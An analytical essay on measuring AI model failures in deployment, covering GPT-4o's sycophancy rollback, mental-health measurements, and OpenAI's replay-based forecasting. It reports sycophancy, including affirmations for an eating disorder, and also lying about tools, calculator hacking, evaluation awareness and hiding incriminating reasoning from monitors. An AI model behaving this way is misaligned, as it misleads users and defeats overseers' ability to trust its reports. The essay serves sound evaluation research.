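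Zhou and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which testers compare agents on many tasks with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. If the ranking or the main conclusions change, the simulated results can't support claims about real users. This check would have exposed the problem in the Oxford study, where the difference between simulated and human results was large enough to show up in a few hundred conversations.

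The 600 conversations in one arm are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if they were all independent and free of some failure, the rule of three would only put its rate below 0.5%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failure-free conversations, or some 16,000 participants if each had as many conversations as in the Oxford study.

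## GPT-4o's sycophancy and the later mental-health measurements

A developer whose product already has hundreds of millions of users can run an A/B test instead of recruiting people for a study. It gives the new model to a small share of users, leaves the rest on the old one and compares how the two groups respond. These users ask their own questions in the real product, so both the mix of requests and the setting are realistic. In April 2025 OpenAI ran such a test on an update to GPT-4o, one of its models in ChatGPT. The results looked good and OpenAI released the update, but it began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

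### The update and its withdrawal

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honest answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item about the incident, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

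The cause lay in reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

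Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved in ordinary conversations:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Experts who tried the model by hand | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

None of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not yet become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

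OpenAI therefore had to choose between good scores and a few testers' impressions. It chose the scores, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account.

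### Why the A/B test missed it

An A/B test gets the shares in the weighted sum right, but the failure rates must also measure the failure in question. OpenAI judged this test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, usage patterns, and preferences between answers. People often like it when a chatbot agrees with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to produce responses that look preferable without being better. Such a model would tend to do well on all of these measures.

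The A/B test was also somewhat circular, because it counted thumbs-ups and training had already rewarded the model for responses that earn them. A good result showed that the training had worked as intended, but gave little independent evidence that its goal was a good one. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The length of a test also matters, because someone may be grateful for bad advice on the day and regret it a month later. OpenAI said in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

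An A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone scores the responses for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), as quoted in the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the company did this four months later. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. On a new offline test, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The two methods gave fairly similar estimates of the improvement, perhaps because OpenAI had chosen offline prompts that resembled real traffic.

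OpenAI also announced several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first.
- It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, a document that sets out how they should behave.
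- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to block releases on qualitative evidence is the most relevant to the April decision, but it will be hard to apply. How much a tester's doubt should count depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI gave no figure for this. If testers find most updates slightly off, it can't block them all.

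*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the two accounts, called the first "paper thin". It also pointed to people whose delusions ChatGPT had been reinforcing since before the update, and its author wanted to know how often this happens. OpenAI's first figures on this, published that October, give only a partial answer.

### Three measurements of sensitive conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. For each of three areas, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how often users show signs of a problem, how well the model handles deliberately hard test cases, and how much less often it gives undesired responses in production traffic. Clinicians also rated some of the model's responses.

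| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard cases, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliance on hard cases, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired responses in production, from August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
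| Fall in undesired responses to hard cases, rated by clinicians, from GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

A model graded each set of hard cases, which contained more than 1,000 conversations. The clinicians rated between 507 and 677 responses in each area. "Compliance" means that a response met OpenAI's guidelines, and "undesired" means that it didn't fully meet them. The clinicians judged for themselves whether a response was desirable.

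### From percentages to people

At 500 million weekly users, 0.15% is 750,000 people. By October ChatGPT had grown, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) put the count at over 1 million. At 0.15%, that implies at least 670 million weekly users.

If 0.05% of the 2.6 billion messages sent each day in June 2025 showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, that would be 1.3 million messages a day. The percentage is a third of the one for users, but the count is larger because each user sends many messages.

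For any of these problems, the two shares are related by a simple formula. If affected users send an average of *k* messages a week that show signs of the problem, and all users send an average of *m* messages of any kind, then:

share of messages = share of users × *k*/*m*

For psychosis or mania, *k*/*m* is 0.01/0.07, or one seventh. With 600 million weekly users, June's traffic would mean about 30 messages per user per week, so an affected user would send about four messages a week that show signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is rough because OpenAI rounds the message share to 0.01%. The true share could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, which puts *k* between about two and six.

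The formula doesn't work for suicide because OpenAI defined the user share and the message share differently. The user share counts people whose conversations explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. The message share counts messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so it includes milder and less obvious cases. Adding the three user shares would also be a mistake, since one person can show signs of more than one problem.

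The 0.15% is a weekly figure, so the share of users affected over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week. OpenAI's figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

### Why the measurements can't replace one another

The user and message shares describe what people write, not how ChatGPT replies. To estimate how many undesired replies people receive, we would have to multiply the number of sensitive messages by the model's failure rate on them, but OpenAI gave only the percentage by which that rate fell. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.3 million messages a day about suicide, the remaining undesired replies would number about 45,500 a day in the first case and 4,550 in the second.

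The October model failed on 9% of the hard cases about suicide. Using that figure for the missing rate would give 117,000 undesired responses a day, which is almost certainly too high because OpenAI selected the cases for their difficulty. Nothing in the publication shows how much too high it is.

The hard cases aren't a reliable guide to the size of the improvement in production either. For psychosis or mania, the failure rate on the hard cases fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, compared with a 65% drop in production. For emotional reliance, it fell by 94%, compared with about 80% in production. The drops were close only for suicide, at 61% on the hard cases and 65% in production.

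Part of the difference may come from how OpenAI chose the cases. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, the company built these tests, like its other production-based ones, around its existing models' failures. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of sensitive prompts, but on mostly different ones. If testers keep only the prompts on which the old model failed, it will score 0% and the new one about 90%, although neither is better. OpenAI had just created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, the two areas with the largest apparent gains. Training on similar cases could have had the same effect.

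The scores also changed when OpenAI ran the tests again. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) included new results for the same August and October models. The August model's score on emotional reliance was 69%, up from 51%. On a test about users' intent to harm themselves, OpenAI had first reported 87% for the August model and 93% for the October model, but in the new results both scored 89%. OpenAI had said that its newest tests might change, but the self-harm test was an older one.

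The clinicians' ratings help check the automated scores, but they compare the October model with GPT-4o, not with the August model. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people guessing at random on an evenly split set would agree half the time. A score of 97% on emotional reliance means that the automated grader found 97% of the responses consistent with OpenAI's guidelines, but clinicians might well object to more than 3% of them.

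### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI describes its prevalence figures as best estimates that may change materially. It compares measuring prevalence to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the relevant conversations.

Even a few false alarms can distort these measurements, as they can for small usage categories. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others would roughly double the reported share.

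Conversations that the system misses could be a more serious problem for the production estimates. The system probably misses conversations in which people express distress indirectly, and ChatGPT may also fail to detect the distress in those conversations. If so, the measured failure rate would be too low, and an update could reduce failures in obvious cases but have little effect on the others.

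The production figures also measure the effect of safeguards outside the model. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm to both the improved model and additional safeguards. By September 2025, the company had begun testing a system that could pass individual sensitive messages to another model, according to its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such safeguards are useful to people in distress, but someone who uses GPT-5 without them can't expect the same reduction.

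### Outside criticism

OpenAI published these figures while facing a lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had filed in August 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* recounts their allegation that ChatGPT had encouraged him over several months. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In October it reported over 95% reliability on a new set of long, difficult conversations, but an average over many conversations can't show what happens to a particular person over months.

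Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that the public should not have to take the company's word that it had fixed these problems (reported by Tangermann in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*). This seems fair, because outsiders can't check the production estimates without access to private conversations, and OpenAI gave neither the underlying failure rates nor margins of error. OpenAI could more easily let outsiders inspect the hard cases, but the programmer Simon Willison found "vanishingly little detail" about what they test beyond the category names.

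### What later system cards report

With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, OpenAI began to report A/B measurements of these problems alongside the offline scores, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% offline, down from 94% for the October model, but seemed slightly better in the A/B test. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor offline but better in the A/B test. That improvement was the only A/B result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence.

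These results could both be correct. The offline cases are mostly very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, so they test whether the new model will break the pattern. Most real conversations don't start that way. But a small A/B test is also bad at detecting rare failures, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of messages are about suicide and the model fails on 2% of them, or one message in 100,000 overall. A test would need about 2.4 million messages in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% rise would take about 165 million. Unlike the April A/B test, which measured something common but irrelevant to the failure, the November tests measured the right thing, but with too few cases.

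By spring 2026 OpenAI had also begun to use simulated users, who keep talking and react to the model's replies. OpenAI reported these scores for its Instant models in May 2026:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

These are shares of the model's messages, whereas the earlier tests scored only the final response in each conversation. The share of conversations with at least one bad reply can be much higher than the share of bad messages. If 8.7% of messages about self-harm break the rules and each conversation has ten replies, about 60% of conversations would include a bad reply if the bad replies occurred independently. The share could be as low as 8.7% if they all fell in the same conversations.

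The drop in emotional reliance for GPT-5.5 Instant was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesired responses in online tests. It said it would investigate the differences between its offline and online results. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement on the same three measures for the larger GPT-5.5 model, and noted that they count only violations of OpenAI's policy. They therefore don't capture replies that follow the policy but fail to help someone in distress.

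OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much a model's failure rate on a hard test can differ from its estimated rate in ordinary use, though for harassment rather than mental health. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of difficult harassment cases. OpenAI also had it rewrite replies in recent conversations, and estimated from these that about 0.056% of all its replies in ordinary use would break the harassment policy, before any other safeguards. The first rate is about 320 times the second, partly because the test cases are harder and partly because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

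OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas when tested with simulated users. OpenAI again reported significant gains in tests on conversations that reveal an intention to cause harm only when read as a whole. In separate tests of how the model treats users under 18, eating disorders were among the areas that improved most.

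## Forecasting failure rates by replaying past conversations

An A/B test measures how a new model behaves in real conversations, but some users have to talk to it before anyone knows how often it fails. A developer can avoid this by taking past conversations, removing the old model's last reply from each, and having the new model write a replacement. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this Deployment Simulation. Their paper appeared in June 2026 with a shorter summary, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Three of the researchers had written a post about "production evaluations" in December 2025, with the same aims of anticipating misalignment and avoiding evaluation awareness. The paper takes its list of misaligned behaviours from that post, with small changes.

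### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from a recent model's traffic and keep each one together with everything that came before it. This is the prefix.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
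4. The researchers write a grader prompt for each kind of failure, freeze it, and count how many replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

All the rates are per reply, so it makes sense to sample messages instead of conversations. A long conversation then contributes more prefixes than a short one, which matches use after release, when long conversations will also contain more replies.

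The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies in the prefix, and the new one might have taken the conversation in a different direction. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not improve meaningfully. This result is somewhat reassuring about average rates, but less so about failures that build up over a long conversation, such as the ones OpenAI had acknowledged in its mental-health work.

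### Which conversations the study used

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of four models, which reason at length before they reply.

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7 to November 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12 to December 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 to January 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
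| GPT-5.4 | March 12 to 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI employees' chats. It also excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It therefore has no conversations in which someone uploads a contract or a medical report and asks what it means, and it leaves out most businesses.

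These gaps can't show up as forecast errors, because the check after release leaves out the same conversations as the forecasts do. If GPT-5.4 fails twice as often when a user attaches a file, the forecasts could match the measured rates and still be too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

### The test on GPT-5.4

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content or poor handling of sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing tool results.

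They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One was to assume that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other used Challenging Prompts, the sets of difficult production conversations whose scores OpenAI publishes in its system cards. Since those scores are far higher than failure rates in ordinary use, the researchers had to convert them. For each category they took the three earlier models and fitted a line

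log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

where *x* is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and *q* its failure rate in production. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation. Only nine of the 20 categories had a set of Challenging Prompts.

The timing was slightly awkward. The researchers registered their forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the measured failure rates until April 21. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but they came from a pipeline that did not exist when OpenAI released the model. (The measured rates come from the second and third weeks after release.)

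To score a forecast *p* against *K* failures in *N* replies, the researchers used the average negative log-likelihood,

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]/*N*

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. They took the difference between the simulation's score and the baseline's in each category and averaged these differences. To see whether chance could explain the average, they reversed the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counted how often the result favoured the simulation at least as much. Nine categories give 512 combinations, and 24 of them did, so *p* = 24/512 = 0.047.

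That figure is the last of three:

| Version of the forecasts | Against Challenging Prompts | Against GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 |
| After corrections | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 |

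The researchers made the corrections after they had seen the outcomes. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts baseline too weak, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Fixing both made the simulation look worse, so the researchers don't appear to have been searching for a favourable result. Williams and colleagues still say that the 0.047 result shouldn't count as confirmatory. The top row is closest to what someone deciding on the release could have known at the time, and in that row the simulation has no significant advantage over either method.

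The simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts also came almost entirely from three categories: sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism. GPT-5.4 did not fail on any of the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line gave a production rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The measured rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was clearly more accurate here, but a line fitted to three points is a fragile way to convert one rate into another, and OpenAI might get better forecasts from the same prompts with a better conversion.

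### How good is an error of 1.5x?

Across all the releases, the median multiplicative error was 1.5x, according to OpenAI. If a failure really occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. (To keep the ratio finite when a count is zero, the researchers add half a failure to each count and one reply to each total.)

In a typical category, replaying conversations forecast GPT-5.4's rate no more accurately than reusing the last model's rate. The median error of the simpler method, calculated from the rates in the paper, is also about 1.5x. The paper's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates (on a log scale) is likewise weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. The measured rates for GPT-5.4 run from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000, and with a range that wide, any method that gets the categories in roughly the right order will produce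 a high correlation.

The typical category is not the one a developer worries about, though. Here are some of the less typical ones, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
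| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was only 4% off, even though the rate tripled. Its forecast for fabricated facts was far off, and because the scoring rule gives common failures more weight, these two categories nearly cancel out in the average. The simulation would have had the better average score if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost more clearly if lying about tools were excluded. One or two categories can easily decide the result of a test on 20, so *p* = 0.66 is weak evidence that the method adds nothing.

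Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It was more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5x between the two models, but in only three of the nine that changed less. However, reusing the old rate is by definition off by at least 1.5x in those 11 categories, so looking at them alone selects the cases where the simpler method does badly. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

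### Forecasting the direction of a change

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a failure than about whether it will become more common, and the method did best at predicting this. In the categories that have Challenging Prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes of at least 1.5x, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, its accuracy on changes of that size was 84%.

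The 13 cases come from three releases, and the researchers made the forecasts for two of those releases in retrospect. Four cases come from GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while Challenging Prompts got two. The two methods disagreed on five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of those five concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score on the difficult prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which counts as wrong. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven.

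These figures start from changes that actually happened, but before release a developer has only the forecast. The paper's rates give a rough idea of how far to trust it. In 12 cases across the three releases and nine categories, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5x, and the rate moved in the forecast direction in ten of them. The forecasts were much less reliable about the size of the change. For example, the simulation forecast that GPT-5.2's self-harm failures would fall by more than a factor of five, but they fell by about 10%.

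The direction of change is easier to forecast than the level because some errors cancel. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, they got a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, but the measured rate was 56.0. The simulation evidently underestimates harassment whichever model it runs. Its forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was far too low, but the small difference between the two simulated rates correctly suggested that not much would change. Multiplying GPT-5.2's measured rate by the ratio of the simulated rates gives 54, much closer to the eventual 63.4.

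### Calculator hacking

Some models have learned to use their browser tool as a calculator while acting as if they had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in these releases.

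Nobody had listed calculator hacking as a failure before GPT-5.1, so no existing test would have counted it. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and they conclude that the audit would also have found it before the real release. This is the best argument for step 3, but it is a single example of a fairly common behaviour, and they call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

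Calculator hacking also produced the method's worst forecast. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied that the problem was nearly solved, when the rate had actually tripled. Chance can't explain an error this large, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the measured rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

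### Imperfect replay and changed prefixes

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't match the live service, or because people send the new model different messages. The researchers separated these by also running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Let *A* be the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's prefixes (the forecast), *B* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and *C* the measured rate. Then

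*A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*)

*A* and *B* use the same model and replay environment, so *A*/*B* reflects only the difference in prefixes. *B* and *C* use the same model and traffic, so *B*/*C* reflects only the difference in environment. These ratios correspond roughly to the change of mix and the change within types in the weighted sum. The two errors can cancel out. For example, if old prefixes double the rate and a poor replay halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

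For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline different from the one ChatGPT used, which they say they have since fixed. The forecast for calculator hacking was the most affected, probably because that behavior depends on how the model uses a live search tool. Tools that read and change outside systems are harder to imitate, and OpenAI has another model generate their responses when it simulates coding agents.

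OpenAI treats this as good news, since engineers can improve a replay but can't control what people will ask. I also see a practical advantage in being able to measure the replay error before release, which a developer can do by simulating the old model and comparing the result with that model's real traffic. However, the developer can't measure in advance an error that affects only the new model.

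The choice of prefixes could probably be improved too. The researchers sampled from the whole period of the previous release, which gives broad coverage. They later found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation comes from changes to the system prompt rather than from users. It is still a reason to sample the most recent weeks, and it helps explain why the previous model's rates were so hard to beat as a forecast.

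### Whether the model can tell a replay from real use

Replaying real conversations should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. The researchers checked this by measuring GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in simulated traffic, using the same two methods described earlier, labelling transcripts and searching the model's written reasoning. They also looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

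| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Simulated traffic looks like real traffic on all three measures. This is largely expected because the prefixes are real traffic, so the result mainly shows that the replay environment left no obvious traces. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, so the result doesn't show whether a new model would notice that a different model had written its earlier replies.

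The 26.8% figure depends heavily on one test. It pools about 10,000 samples from 15 tests, and around 6,000 of them come from a test of whether the model will sabotage a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 43.7% of those samples, seemingly because the test is itself about evaluations. In eight of the other 14 tests, the model never mentioned being tested.

A monitor that read the reasoning also rated, from 0 to 4, how much stated awareness influenced the model's decisions. The average rating was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0003 in simulated traffic. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, not an experimental test of cause and effect.

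### What a probe detects

Some researchers have looked for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activations instead of its words. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using those activations. High accuracy seems to show that the model represents the difference. However, Devbunova (2026) argues in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that such a probe may only be detecting format, since test prompts tend to be multiple-choice questions and ordinary prompts don't.

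To separate the two, she had another model rewrite ordinary user requests as benchmark questions. A probe trained in the usual way, on the activations of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. The probe classed almost none of the requests as tests when they were rewritten only to have the tone of formal academic prose. It also missed every test prompt written as casual conversation, and every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench.

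Devbunova then trained a probe on a mixture of tests and ordinary requests, each in both formats. This probe classed only 7.2% of the rewritten requests as tests and correctly identified all the conversational test prompts. She infers that a probe can learn the real distinction when format no longer separates tests from ordinary requests. But her conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection instead. The study also covers only one small model and linear probes, and Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

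The finding about probes doesn't directly apply to OpenAI's detector, which was a model answering a question. But that detector also seems to have relied largely on format cues.

### Newer models mention tests more often

The match between real and simulated traffic may be weakening for coding agents. In September 2026 OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

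Astra may talk about tests more than the mixture of models behind the original traffic, and the gap between Astra and Sol on identical tasks supports this. OpenAI prefers a different measure, in which a judge tries to pick the real version of a task from a pair. The judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also reran its comparison on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, and Astra's advantage over Sol in serious misbehaviour barely changed. Both checks help, though the second can't detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

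The tendency seems to come from training. OpenAI tracked it in an earlier model, o3, during reinforcement learning meant only to improve the model's abilities. The share of responses on alignment tests that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included none. One explanation is that thinking about how a task is scored helps a model score well on almost any task.

### What replay can't forecast

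Replay can't find failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the lowest detectable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average and often none. If it contains none, the rule of three shows only that the failure rate is below about one in 67,000, with 95% confidence. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, a failure in one of every 200,000 messages would happen about 13,000 times a day.

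The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release, found nothing new, and concluded that no new kind of misaligned behaviour was occurring more often than about once in 35,000 replies. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. A failure at exactly that rate would be expected 20 times in the sample, and the chance of its appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. With ten such failures, the chance that at least one would appear fewer than ten times is at most about 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but calculator hacking is almost the only evidence for the assumption about what the audit can detect.

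Oversampling the riskiest conversations and then correcting for it, as in the reweighting described earlier, could lower both floors, and Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions. Oversampling wouldn't help with failures that no past conversation would provoke. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will start asking for it, and the old prefixes won't contain those requests. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work between models that differ more.

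Grader errors are harder to notice, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured rate. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 of every 100,000 replies. If the true failure rate per 100,000 replies is 10 in the simulation and 30 after release, the graded rates will be about 110 and 130. The forecast will then appear to be off by 1.2x when it is off by 3x. A small published error therefore shows that the grader flags simulated and live replies at similar rates, but the forecast of the true failure rate could still be far off.

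Several categories also depend on the model's reasoning being readable. A fabricated fact, for example, counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew better. If a later model leaves such remarks out of its reasoning, its measured rate will fall even if it deceives people just as often, and the check after release will show the same fall. In a test where OpenAI's o3 could falsify a log, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between late training and release, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

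The problem is more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI, has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A forecast that Astra will deceive users less often than Sol would therefore need support from tests based only on what the model does.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has started to publish these forecasts. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, based on conversations with GPT-5.5. OpenAI expected about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and poor responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected Sol to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, but this is limited reassurance because the forecast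 for GPT-5.4 was also close to zero.

OpenAI identified these changes using a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories and no real changes, this would produce up to about two false alarms on average. However, OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, which removes the kind of bias that spoiled the harassment forecast. It also reports how well the replay reproduced GPT-5.5's real traffic, with a median error of 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misaligned behaviour. In several misalignment categories, the error was too large to be explained by chance.

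The GPT-5.5 card included similar estimates, but the July card does not compare them with what happened after release. OpenAI explains there that it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and says it will prioritize making one possible in future.
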